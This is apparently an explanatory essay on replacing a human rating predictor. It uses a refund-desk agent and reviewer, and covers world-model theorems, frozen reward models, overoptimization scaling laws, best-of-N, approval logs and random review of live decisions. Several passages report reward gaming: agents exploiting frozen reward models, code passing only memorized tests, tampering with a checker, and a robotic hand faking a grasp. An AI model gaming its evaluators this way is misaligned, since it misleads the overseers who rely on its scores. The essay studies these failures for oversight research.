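A different argument for an implicit predictor starts from what an agent can do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent with broad enough abilities must encode a model of its environment in its policy, however its designers built or trained it. They make two main assumptions:

- **The environment:** It has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what follows each action never change.
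- **The agent:** It accepts any goal made of up to *n* steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. It achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability.

Let *P* be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can query the policy can then calculate an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

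The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often customers accept store credit, in an environment simple enough that we can repeat the same offer 100 times. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a left button and then see at most *k* acceptances, or press a right button and then see more than *k*. Its choice shows which outcome is more likely according to its policy. As we raise *k* from zero, a competent agent switches from right to left close to the expected number of acceptances. If it switches at 70, the acceptance rate is about 70%.

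A goal with a hundred offers is 201 steps deep, because each offer takes two steps and the button takes one. With *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.05 for a hundred offers but could be as large as 0.15 for ten. Agents that can achieve longer goals therefore have to encode more accurate models.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals built from up to 50 repetitions, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour. It adds little evidence that agents without a built-in model develop one, because these agents already planned with an explicit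 learned model.

Arthur, however, is myopic because it chooses each action only for the rating of that action. MONA's training objective also aims to produce myopic agents. Richens and colleagues prove that the result does not hold for such agents. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must reach on the next step, its policy gives no information about the size of any transition probability. For example, choosing a refund over a refusal would be optimal whether both had a 90% chance of success or both had a 10% chance.

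In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) extends the theorem to agents that do well on average and sometimes act at random. He agrees about the myopic case, noting that a constant policy can be enough for immediate control.

A myopic agent's choices can still sometimes reveal ratings. At the refund desk, asking Hugh always scores 0.70. If Arthur chooses well and pays a refund, an observer who knows that score can infer that the refund's expected rating is at least 0.70. The proof for myopic agents has no option with a known score to compare against.

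### Does the theorem apply to Hugh?

Suppose someone gives Arthur a long-term goal instead, such as getting Hugh to approve more than 70 of the next 100 refunds. Hugh's approval is now part of the environment, and the theorem appears to require a policy that encodes how likely he is to approve. But Hugh is a poor fit for its assumptions:

- He gets tired and changes his mind, so the probabilities change.
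- If he loses trust in Arthur and shuts it down, Arthur can't return to the earlier state.
- Each request is new, so Arthur can't repeat the same action in the same situation 100 times.
- Arthur can't observe his thoughts.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirement that the agent observe everything. It also covers randomized policies, provided δ is below one half. However, the goals it considers still refer to the true, hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent needn't know the underlying world.

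A long-term goal about ratings may require Arthur to predict the ratings Hugh enters, but it doesn't follow that Arthur must represent Hugh's reasons for them. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish internal states that its tasks never test.

### Choosing well when conditions change

An earlier theorem comes closer to Arthur's case because it concerns single decisions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent whose score depends on its decision and on surrounding facts that the decision doesn't affect. They assume the agent still chooses well, without retraining, when someone changes those facts in many different ways and tells it about each change. In almost all such tasks, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of everything that influences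 the score.

Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. To assess these patients without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The refund desk shows how choices can reveal this kind of knowledge. Arthur switches from asking to refunding when the chance that the lamp broke in transit reaches 75%. Suppose an experimenter knows Hugh's ratings, but not the ordinary chance *p* that a lamp like this one broke in transit. She tells Arthur that she has made sure a random share *q* of the lamps broke in transit and left the rest alone. If Arthur starts refunding at *q* = 0.5, then

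$$0.5 + 0.5p = 0.75$$

so *p* is 50%. Arthur's policy encoded that figure without ever outputting it.

The theorem takes the scoring function as known, so it doesn't directly show that Arthur must learn what Hugh values. We can include Hugh by treating his verdict on each option as one of the surrounding facts and scoring Arthur by Hugh's verdict on the option it chose. This fits the theorem only if Arthur's action can't change Hugh's verdicts. Arthur would then have to handle a new courier, a new returns policy and Hugh becoming stricter about late claims, all without retraining. An agent that could do this for every relevant change would have to encode what causes Hugh's verdicts, which is a human model in a strong sense.

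Most refund desks don't need that much robustness. If the returns policy changes, Hugh can keep reviewing 100 actions a day while the training algorithm uses his new scores to update Arthur. Arthur would perform worse until it caught up, but it wouldn't need to predict how the change would affect Hugh's ratings.

### Which kinds of prediction are optional?

An agent that scores well must be somewhat sensitive to Hugh's ratings. Nayebi's proof starts from the fact that an agent choosing between two options can't often pick the much worse one and still score close to the maximum. When Arthur is 95% confident that the lamp broke in transit, a refund has an expected rating of 0.86 and a refusal 0.14. If these were the only options and Arthur's average score were within 5% of the best possible, it could refuse at most 6% of the time. A policy that scores well across many requests must therefore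 distinguish those where Hugh clearly favours a refund from those where he clearly favours a refusal.

Engineers can leave out any component that outputs ratings, and they can decide whether training makes the policy store the differences between ratings. They can also reduce the need for Arthur to model how Hugh thinks by retraining when conditions change. Arthur may still contain such a model, especially if the policy began as a language model.

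The theorems also don't show what a policy does with the information it contains. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out. In one experiment that Richens and Everitt describe, a language model that predicted legal moves in the board game Othello had developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

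A similar test could work on Arthur. Researchers would train a small program, called a probe, to read Hugh's likely rating of a refund from the activity of Arthur's network. They would then lower the rating inside the network and see whether Arthur switched from refunding to asking. A switch would be evidence that Arthur uses a prediction of Hugh's rating to choose. Reading the rating successfully would be weaker evidence on its own because, as Richens and colleagues point out, the knowledge might be in the probe instead of the agent.

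## Could a fixed rating oracle replace the predictor?

A policy trained directly on Hugh's scores may not need a component that outputs ratings, but it does need Hugh to keep scoring. A fixed rating oracle would also do the scoring for Hugh, who would only have to build it once.

A fixed rating oracle can be anything from a table to a large neural network. The options differ in how much information about Hugh they contain and in what they return for requests he never considered.

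### A table of every rating

The simplest oracle is a lookup table. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues mention it as the extreme case of a learned reward function. With unlimited data of the right kind, a large enough model could just store every answer.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no questions describe every refund request. They might include whether the item cost less than $50, whether it broke in transit and whether the customer has claimed before. Hugh then has to provide

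$$2^{20} \times 4 = 4{,}194{,}304 \text{ ratings}$$

At five minutes per rating, this takes about 350,000 hours, or 175 years of full-time work. If he rates all four actions together, it still takes 44 years. Every extra question doubles the total. Hugh could skip combinations that never occur, but he would have to know in advance which ones those are.

Once the table exists, Arthur needs only four lookups per request. If it doesn't know whether the lamp broke in transit, it looks up both cases and weights the ratings by the probability of each. If it is 60% confident that the lamp did break in transit, a refund gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, the same as before. Arthur still has to predict what happened to the lamp. Under the original rule, its estimate also included uncertainty about Hugh's verdict, which the table removes.

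The oracle contains Hugh's verdicts but nothing about how he reaches them. It predicts his verdicts in about a million situations, so it is a human model in the narrowest sense, but nobody could use it to predict what he would say about anything else.

The table gives the wrong ratings without any warning when a request has an important feature that none of the 20 questions covers. For example, a customer writes that the broken lamp gave her daughter an electric shock. If none of the questions is about injuries, the table returns the ratings for an ordinary broken lamp and Arthur pays the refund. Hugh would have phoned the customer and stopped selling the lamp.

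Arthur may also learn things after Hugh finishes the table. If Arthur notices that 40 customers have sent in the same photograph of a broken lamp, the table has no entry for that, so its ratings can't take it into account.

### Written rules

Rules take much less of Hugh's time. "Refund any item under $50" covers half the table, or 524,288 situations, because price is one of the 20 questions. Hugh could write ten such rules in a morning, though he would lose the exceptions he would have made case by case. The rulebook's only information about him is his choice of thresholds and exceptions.

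A rulebook can also have a catch-all for cases it doesn't list, such as rating "ask Hugh" at 0.70 and every other action at 0. Hugh has time for only 96 requests a day, so the other rules have to settle 99% of all requests. The catch-all wouldn't help with the electric shock if the lamp cost $30, because the rule about cheap items would already apply.

A simple program can apply a rule about prices, but not "refund customers who acted in good faith", because someone has to judge what good faith is. AI developers face the same difficulty when they train language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. A rubric for Arthur's replies might give three points for explaining the decision clearly and two for a sincere apology, and take away five for a promise the shop can't keep. Developers usually have a language model read each reply and award the points.

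The rubric is fixed, but the grader needs a lot of knowledge about people to recognize a sincere apology. It may have none about Hugh in particular. A rubric like this one therefore doesn't keep models of humans out of the system, but it may help avoid errors in predicting Hugh, because he can read and correct it.

### Programs that check the answer

In parts of mathematics and programming, a fixed oracle can replace the predictor without modeling a human. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts a correct proof whether or not any person would have thought of it. Unit tests similarly run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers.

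AI developers now train language models on checks like these and call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each problem, the model might write 16 solutions. The program gives a 1 to each solution that passes and a 0 to the others. If four pass, the average score is 0.25, so the training algorithm raises the probability of the passing solutions with a weight of 0.75 and lowers the probability of the failing ones with a weight of 0.25. This is the policy gradient from the previous section, with the program's score in place of Hugh's rating.

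The program can replace Hugh because it checks whether a proof is correct, and he would approve only correct proofs. The choice of theorem or tests reflects his wishes.

Checking an answer can also be far easier than finding it. Leike and colleagues use the example of a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a trip, but a program can check a proposed one quickly. An agent can generate many candidates and discard those that fail the check. If 1% of an agent's solutions are correct, a batch of 100 contains at least one correct solution 63% of the time, and a batch of 500 does 99% of the time. With a perfect checker, a larger search never makes the result worse.

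Real checkers let some wrong answers through. Suppose the tests check a sorting program on only three lists. A program that has stored those three answers would pass, even though it can't sort anything else. If such false passes make up 0.1% of all solutions and correct solutions make up 1%, then 91% of passing solutions are correct. On a harder problem, where only 0.01% of solutions are correct and the rate of false passes is the same, 9% of passing solutions are correct.

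An agent might also interfere with the checker. Leike and colleagues note that a player of Super Mario World can run arbitrary code from inside the game and could in theory use it to raise the score. They consider existing examples of such interference somewhat contrived. Better tests wouldn't prevent it, but isolating the checker from the agent's code might.

A program at the refund desk could check that the amount matches the invoice and that the account belongs to the customer, but not whether the customer deserved the money. Arthur also can't pay a refund to see what happens and then take it back, the way it could throw away a failed proof.

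The shop could instead have a program score each refund by whether the customer bought something else within 90 days. But this program would score results, so an agent that chose refunds to maximize the score would be goal-directed, with repeat purchases as its goal.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that selecting answers by a known correct score works very well but isn't possible in the vast majority of real-world settings, where the standard practice is to use a learned reward model.

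### A frozen reward model

Engineers can train a reward model on human judgments to score actions, then freeze it, meaning they stop updating its weights. The frozen model can rate any action, including a reply that nobody has written before.

A fixed rating oracle is still a predictor. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, interpret their reward model as a "preference predictor" and train it to match an annotator's choices. If engineers train such a model on Hugh's ratings and freeze it on Friday night, it stops improving but still contains the same information about him on Saturday.

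Freezing the rating model solves the problem of the fraudster who gets hold of Hugh's keyboard. Nobody can enter new ratings into a frozen model, so Arthur has no reason to predict them.

A reward model built on a language model might also handle the electric shock properly, because its training text gives it knowledge the table lacks about injuries and how people react to them.

However, the model returns a score even when it has no good basis for one. Leike and colleagues point out that learned models usually give meaningful predictions only for inputs similar to their training data. They suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a human, but they don't know of a principled solution.

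A reward model can inherit human weaknesses too. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano warns that when people score an agent's actions, the agent may choose actions that distort the judgment of anyone who looks at them. A proof assistant has no such judgment to distort, but a model trained on people's judgments might give a high score to a manipulative message that would have fooled them.

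### Optimizing against a frozen evaluator

Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when an agent trains against a frozen reward model. They used nine Atari games and hid the score from the agent. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. A program that knew the real score made the comparisons in most runs, and human contractors made them in others.

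In the normal procedure, the agent and the reward model trained together, with new comparisons arriving throughout. For the test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch. Although the new agent had a fully trained reward model from the start, it didn't do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising as the agent exploited loopholes in the model, while the real score collapsed.

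When the agent and the reward model trained together, annotators could mark down an exploit once it became common in the agent's play. Performance sometimes dropped but then recovered. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models, though they note that agents can exploit hand-written reward functions too.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as the search intensifies. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. They optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n*, in which the language model generates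 *n* responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α is the initial benefit of optimizing and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

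For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *n* is about 1,400 and falls only to 1.16 when *n* is 60,000. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion responses. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, because the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, although it also takes a larger divergence to overoptimize.

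Each task was a single response to a prompt, so overoptimization doesn't require planning ahead, and a myopic agent like Arthur can overoptimize too.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both made the problem less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. If each comparison takes Hugh five minutes, he would need about 167 hours to make 2,000 of them.

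The gold model makes these measurements possible, but it leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, so the formulas might not hold for more capable models.

Leaving out the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality.

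Arthur has little room to search for errors in the ratings if it can only choose among its four original actions, but the danger is much greater if it writes its own replies.

### How much search can a frozen model support?

Suppose Arthur drafts *N* replies to each customer and sends the one the frozen model scores highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close this gets to the best possible reply. With ratings from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, their bound on the shortfall is

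$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

*C* is large if Arthur rarely drafts the kind of reply that an ideal agent would send, and ε is the reward model's typical error on his ordinary drafts. More drafts make it more likely that one is good, which shrinks the first term, but also that one is a rare reply that the model badly overrates, which increases the second term.

For example, with *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01:

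| Drafts | Too few good drafts | Errors in the reward model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 150 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

So a model that is off by only 0.01 on ordinary drafts can still lead Arthur to a very bad choice if Arthur searches through thousands of them. Huang and colleagues prove that this happens on some problems, so the second term reflects a real risk and not just a loose bound.

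They also propose a more cautious method. It picks at random from the drafts that score above a threshold, favouring higher scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. No reply's probability can rise above a fixed multiple of what it was before, and the guarantee doesn't get worse as *N* grows. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-*N* rose and then fell, while the cautious method kept its gains. But Arthur's rule is to take the action with the highest expected rating, so using this method means giving up part of the rule.

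Sriraman and Block defend best-of-*N* using a different measure, the win rate, which is how often the chosen response beats an ordinary one. They prove that best-of-*N* is optimal by this measure if *N* is well chosen. Too large an *N* still leads to overoptimization, but they offer a variant that removes this problem.

The average rating used by Huang and colleagues is a better measure for Arthur than a win rate, which ignores how much is at stake. In the bridge example, driving across beats staying put 99% of the time, but the bridge collapses the other 1%.

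More ratings make a frozen model more reliable, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the improvement that any method can get from *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*. Leaving out constants, it is

$$\text{gain} \lesssim \sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

A dataset of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* different responses and contains no information about any others, so even a perfect analysis of it can only find the best of those 2*M*. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of many randomly drawn responses improves only with the square root of the logarithm of the number drawn.

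To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and tried best-of-*N* with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its slow growth. The pattern also held when noise made about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's real preference.

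By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 25%, but at five minutes per comparison it would raise Hugh's workload from 250 hours to 25,000. The formula also suggests that Arthur would gain little by increasing the number of drafts faster than the number of comparisons, because the KL divergence of best-of-*N* is roughly log *N*. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the law with human raters or by training a policy.

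### Retraining the evaluator between rounds

Engineers can also stop treating the evaluator as fixed. They optimize the policy for a while, collect new comparisons of its latest responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning formula predicts for this. If *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

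The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the second round adds 0.69β*d*, the third 0.41β*d* and the fourth 0.29β*d*. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold score turned negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, with each round restarted from the original policy, the score stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, which fits the formula's prediction of shrinking gains. Some overoptimization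 remained after the fourth.

Two choices made a large difference. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best, partly because it had more data. But models trained only on the latest batch still did much better than the first round, so both the freshness and the number of comparisons mattered. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had already overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

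Retraining mainly fixes errors that appear when the policy starts producing unfamiliar responses. Suppose longer replies were always better in Hugh's original comparisons. The model learns to reward length, and Arthur starts sending customers three-page replies. Hugh sees some of these, rates them poorly, and the next model stops rewarding them.

One remaining error is ordinary noise in the scores, which Gao and colleagues associate with α. If noise makes up 20% of the variance, under their simplest assumptions a reply that scores one point above average is only 0.8 points better than average. In their formula, retraining does not reduce this gap, although a larger pool of comparisons might reduce the noise.

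Hugh's own mistakes in judgment also remain. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If a reply looks honest to Hugh but isn't, he will approve it again in the next round, and the new model will learn the same mistake.

Retraining also can't fix replies Arthur has already sent or exploits Hugh never sees. If Arthur makes a particular mistake once a day and Hugh reviews a random 1% of requests, Hugh will see it about once every 100 days. Each new batch of 1,000 comparisons would take him 83 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work.

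## Could a log of past approvals replace the predictor?

Retraining needs new ratings from Hugh, but the refund desk also has his old ones. If he reviews 100 requests a day, after ten days the approval log contains 1,000 requests, each with the action Arthur took and Hugh's verdict on it. There are three ways to use it:

- **Replay:** When a new request exactly matches a logged one, Arthur repeats the action if Hugh approved of it.
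- **Evaluation:** Engineers estimate the average rating that a new policy would have received.
- **Training:** Engineers fit a model to the log and let the model handle new requests.

A model trained on the log to output ratings is a predictor, and one trained to output actions may be an implicit predictor, like a policy trained with DPO. Only replaying the log or using it for evaluation avoids predicting how Hugh would rate a new request, so only those uses could replace the predictor.

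### Replaying old verdicts

Replay uses the log as a lookup table, but most of the rows are missing. The 20 yes-or-no questions in the earlier example distinguish 1,048,576 kinds of request. A log of 1,000 requests covers at most 0.1% of them, and a year of reviews covers at most 3.5%. Common kinds of request would match more often than these percentages suggest, but almost no requests will match if Arthur has to match the customer's whole message.

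Engineers could also accept requests that are similar to ones in the log. But this assumes that Hugh would rate similar requests the same way, which is a prediction about Hugh. The comparison can probably ignore the customer's name without harm, but it has to take account of the sentence about an electric shock.

Even an exact match is of limited use if Hugh disapproved of the logged action. The agent then learns from the log that a refund was wrong, but not whether he would have preferred a refusal or store credit.

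### Estimating the score of a new policy

Search engine operators and advertisers have a similar problem. They know which of the displayed results or ads people clicked, but not what people would have done with others. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, describe such logs as biased, because they contain too many of the actions the old system tended to choose, and incomplete, because they contain no feedback on the actions it didn't take.

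The bias can be corrected if the old system chose its actions at random and recorded the probability of each choice, called its propensity. For a log of *n* requests, the inverse-propensity estimate of a new policy's average rating is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i \, \frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{p_i}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is Hugh's rating of the logged action *a<sub>i</sub>* in situation *s<sub>i</sub>*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the old system's probability of choosing that action, and π(*a<sub>i</sub>*|*s<sub>i</sub>*) is the new policy's probability of choosing it. An action that the old system chose 10% of the time appears in the log a tenth as often as it would if the system always chose it, and dividing by 0.1 corrects for this.

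Suppose that Arthur granted each of the 1,000 refund requests with 90% probability and otherwise refused it. Hugh approved 720 of the 900 refunds and 60 of the 100 refusals. An approval counts as 1 and a disapproval as 0.

To evaluate a policy that always refuses, the formula ignores the refunds and counts each approved refusal ten times:

$$\hat{V}(\text{always refuse}) = \frac{60 \times 10}{1{,}000} = 0.60$$

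For a policy that always refunds, each approved refund counts 1/0.9 times, which gives 0.80.

| New policy | Weight of each matching action | Estimated rating | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refund | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Always refuse | 10 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| Always offer credit | No matching actions | None | None |

The estimate for refusals is much less certain because a few heavily weighted verdicts determine it. Each logged request contributes 10 with probability 6% and otherwise 0, so the variance is 100 × 0.06 − 0.6² = 5.64. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.075. To make this estimate as precise as the one for refunds, Hugh would have to review about 22,700 requests, or 227 days' work at 100 a day.

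In this example, the plain approval rates, 60 out of 100 and 720 out of 900, give the same estimates. The weights matter when the old system's choices depended on the request. Suppose half the requests were for cheap items and half for expensive ones, and Arthur refused 2% of the cheap requests and 18% of the expensive ones, which still makes 100 refusals. If Hugh approved 2 of the 10 cheap refusals and 58 of the 90 expensive ones, the plain approval rate is still 60%. But the weighted estimate for always refusing is 0.42, because the weighting corrects for how rarely Arthur refused cheap requests.

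A single approved refusal of a cheap item now counts 50 times. Swaminathan and Joachims cap such weights, which reduces the variance but introduces a bias. In the original example, a cap of 5 would cut the estimate for always refusing from 0.60 to 0.30 and halve its standard error. Swaminathan and Joachims also penalize policies with uncertain estimates, so that a policy isn't chosen because of a few lucky verdicts.

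Engineers can use evaluation to find which of ten hand-written refund policies Hugh would probably have liked best, without predicting his rating of any particular request. However, Arthur can't use it to decide what to do about the next broken lamp. Evaluation also becomes harder to distinguish from training as the number of candidate policies grows. Swaminathan and Joachims adjust a policy step by step to improve their estimate of how well it performs. A policy trained this way may contain an implicit predictor.

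### Coverage

For always offering credit, the formula returns an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0, because no logged action matches and every term is therefore zero. The estimate contains no information about credit, even though the zero standard error makes it look precise.

Swaminathan and Joachims show that this can badly mislead a training algorithm. If the log recorded how strongly Hugh disapproved, with lower numbers being better, and missing actions counted as 0, a policy could get a perfect score by avoiding every action in the log. They recommend scaling the scores so that missing actions get the worst possible score instead. This is cautious, but a policy trained on the log would then never choose a missing action such as credit, even if Hugh would always approve of it.

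The log needs good **coverage**, which is the extent to which it contains the actions that a new policy would take. A simple measure is the largest ratio between the new policy's probability of an action and the old policy's probability of it. This ratio is 1.11 for always refunding, 10 for always refusing and infinite for always offering credit.

More data of the same kind can't fix an infinite ratio. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that if the old system never took some actions, learning can remain suboptimal no matter how large the log becomes. This is a problem for Arthur's original rule, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected rating takes the same action every time it faces the same evidence. Its log contains no alternatives for engineers to evaluate.

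Coverage also limits what engineers can conclude without weights. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) bounds the difference between a model's results on a fixed dataset and in deployment by the total variation distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. At the refund desk, Hugh approved 78% of all logged actions. A policy of always refunding is 10 percentage points from the old policy by this measure, so its approval rate on the same kind of requests must lie between 68% and 88%. Always refusing is 90 points away, so the bound allows any approval rate from 0% to 100%.

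### Ratings for actions nobody took

An approval log can be more complete than a log of clicks. People can click only on advertisements they were shown, but Hugh judges an action without observing its results, so he can rate an offer of credit that Arthur never made. Christiano's 2014 design allows this, since Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time step.

If Hugh rated every option for each of the 1,000 requests, engineers wouldn't need weights. They could average his ratings of the options a new policy would have chosen. The standard error for always refusing would fall from 0.075 to about 0.015, and they could estimate credit too. Hugh would have to give 4,000 ratings instead of 1,000, although he could save time by rating all four options together.

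Alternatively, Arthur could take a random action on 1% of requests. With 10,000 requests a day, this would add about 25 examples of each action to the log every day, but some customers would get the wrong decision.

Neither solution works well when Arthur writes its own replies, because the log would contain only replies that someone or something had already written.

### Reviewing a random sample of live decisions

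A log with perfect coverage can still become outdated. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano discusses two familiar problems with training a system on labelled data and then deploying it. One is drift, where the task changes and the old data becomes less relevant. For example, the shop might switch to a courier that breaks more parcels. The other is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that doesn't hold in deployment. If most of the late claims in the log came from abroad, Arthur might learn to refuse foreign customers, even though Hugh objected only to the delay.

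Christiano's solution is to have a person label an unpredictable random subset of the system's live decisions, and to keep training on those labels. He uses the same method in his design for a human in the counterfactual loop, where Arthur makes its decision before a coin flip determines whether Hugh reviews it.

Since Arthur can't tell which decisions Hugh will review, the reviewed decisions can't differ noticeably from the rest. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee that if the system behaves well on the training data, it must also behave well on the other data. An old log can't provide this guarantee because new requests may differ from logged ones in ways that affect what Arthur does.

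The guarantee also removes the coverage problem. If Hugh approves 80 of the 100 decisions he reviews today, the estimated approval rate for all 10,000 is 80%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Engineers don't need to know the probability of each action. If Arthur starts offering credit, some of those offers will appear in the sample.

A small sample can easily miss rare mistakes. If Hugh reviews 300 decisions over three days and finds nothing wrong, he can be 95% confident that Arthur gets fewer than 1% wrong, which still allows almost 100 bad decisions a day.

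Continued reviews help with drift because the new courier's parcels appear in the sample as soon as they arrive. Christiano also imagines learners that use the order of the data to follow trends and anticipate changes. But in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai warns that a system based on current methods might perform very badly, possibly in a malign way, while it is still adjusting.

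Christiano claims only that spurious correlations are unlikely to make a learner of roughly human ability "predictably behave badly." If punctual foreign customers start making claims, some of Arthur's wrongful refusals will reach Hugh, and training can then correct the error, though too late for the customers Arthur has already refused.

Dai adds that the system's output must not influence the labels. If Arthur shows Hugh a predicted rating of 0.9 while he is still deciding, Hugh may give a rating closer to 0.9 and make the prediction come true. Hugh should therefore give his rating before he sees the prediction.

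Christiano expects random labelling to be overkill in most cases, and he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to choose training examples. He values the method mainly because it shows that there is a robust solution that takes relatively few resources. Unlike a finished log, though, it requires Hugh to keep reviewing decisions.

### Experiments with new approvals

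Several experiments have compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of judgments, with online training, which also uses judgments of what the agent does as it learns. In some, the new judgments come from the same source as the originals, so these experiments show the value of consulting the overseer again.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of this kind. Agents learned Atari games and simulated robotics tasks by the procedure that Ibarz and colleagues later used, with new comparisons of short clips arriving throughout training. In one variation, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, when the agent had barely learned anything. They used 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game, all from a program that had access to the true score.

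The agents that learned from early comparisons performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent encounters different situations as it improves, so a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. They conclude that feedback generally has to be "intertwined" with learning rather than given all at once.

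The reward model that Ibarz and colleagues froze had a different problem, since it had already learned from comparisons collected throughout training.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why new judgments are valuable. It compares ordinary DPO with an online version that repeatedly generates pairs of responses with the current policy, collects judgments of which response in each pair is better, and updates the policy.

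Let *C* measure how poorly the starting policy covers the ideal one, and let ε be the error that remains after training. When poor coverage is the main obstacle, and leaving out constants, the number of comparisons each method needs is roughly

$$n_{\text{offline}} \sim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad n_{\text{online}} \sim C \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

With *C* = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, offline training needs about 100,000 comparisons and online training about 2,300. At five minutes per comparison, Hugh would need about four years of full-time work for offline training and about five weeks for online training.

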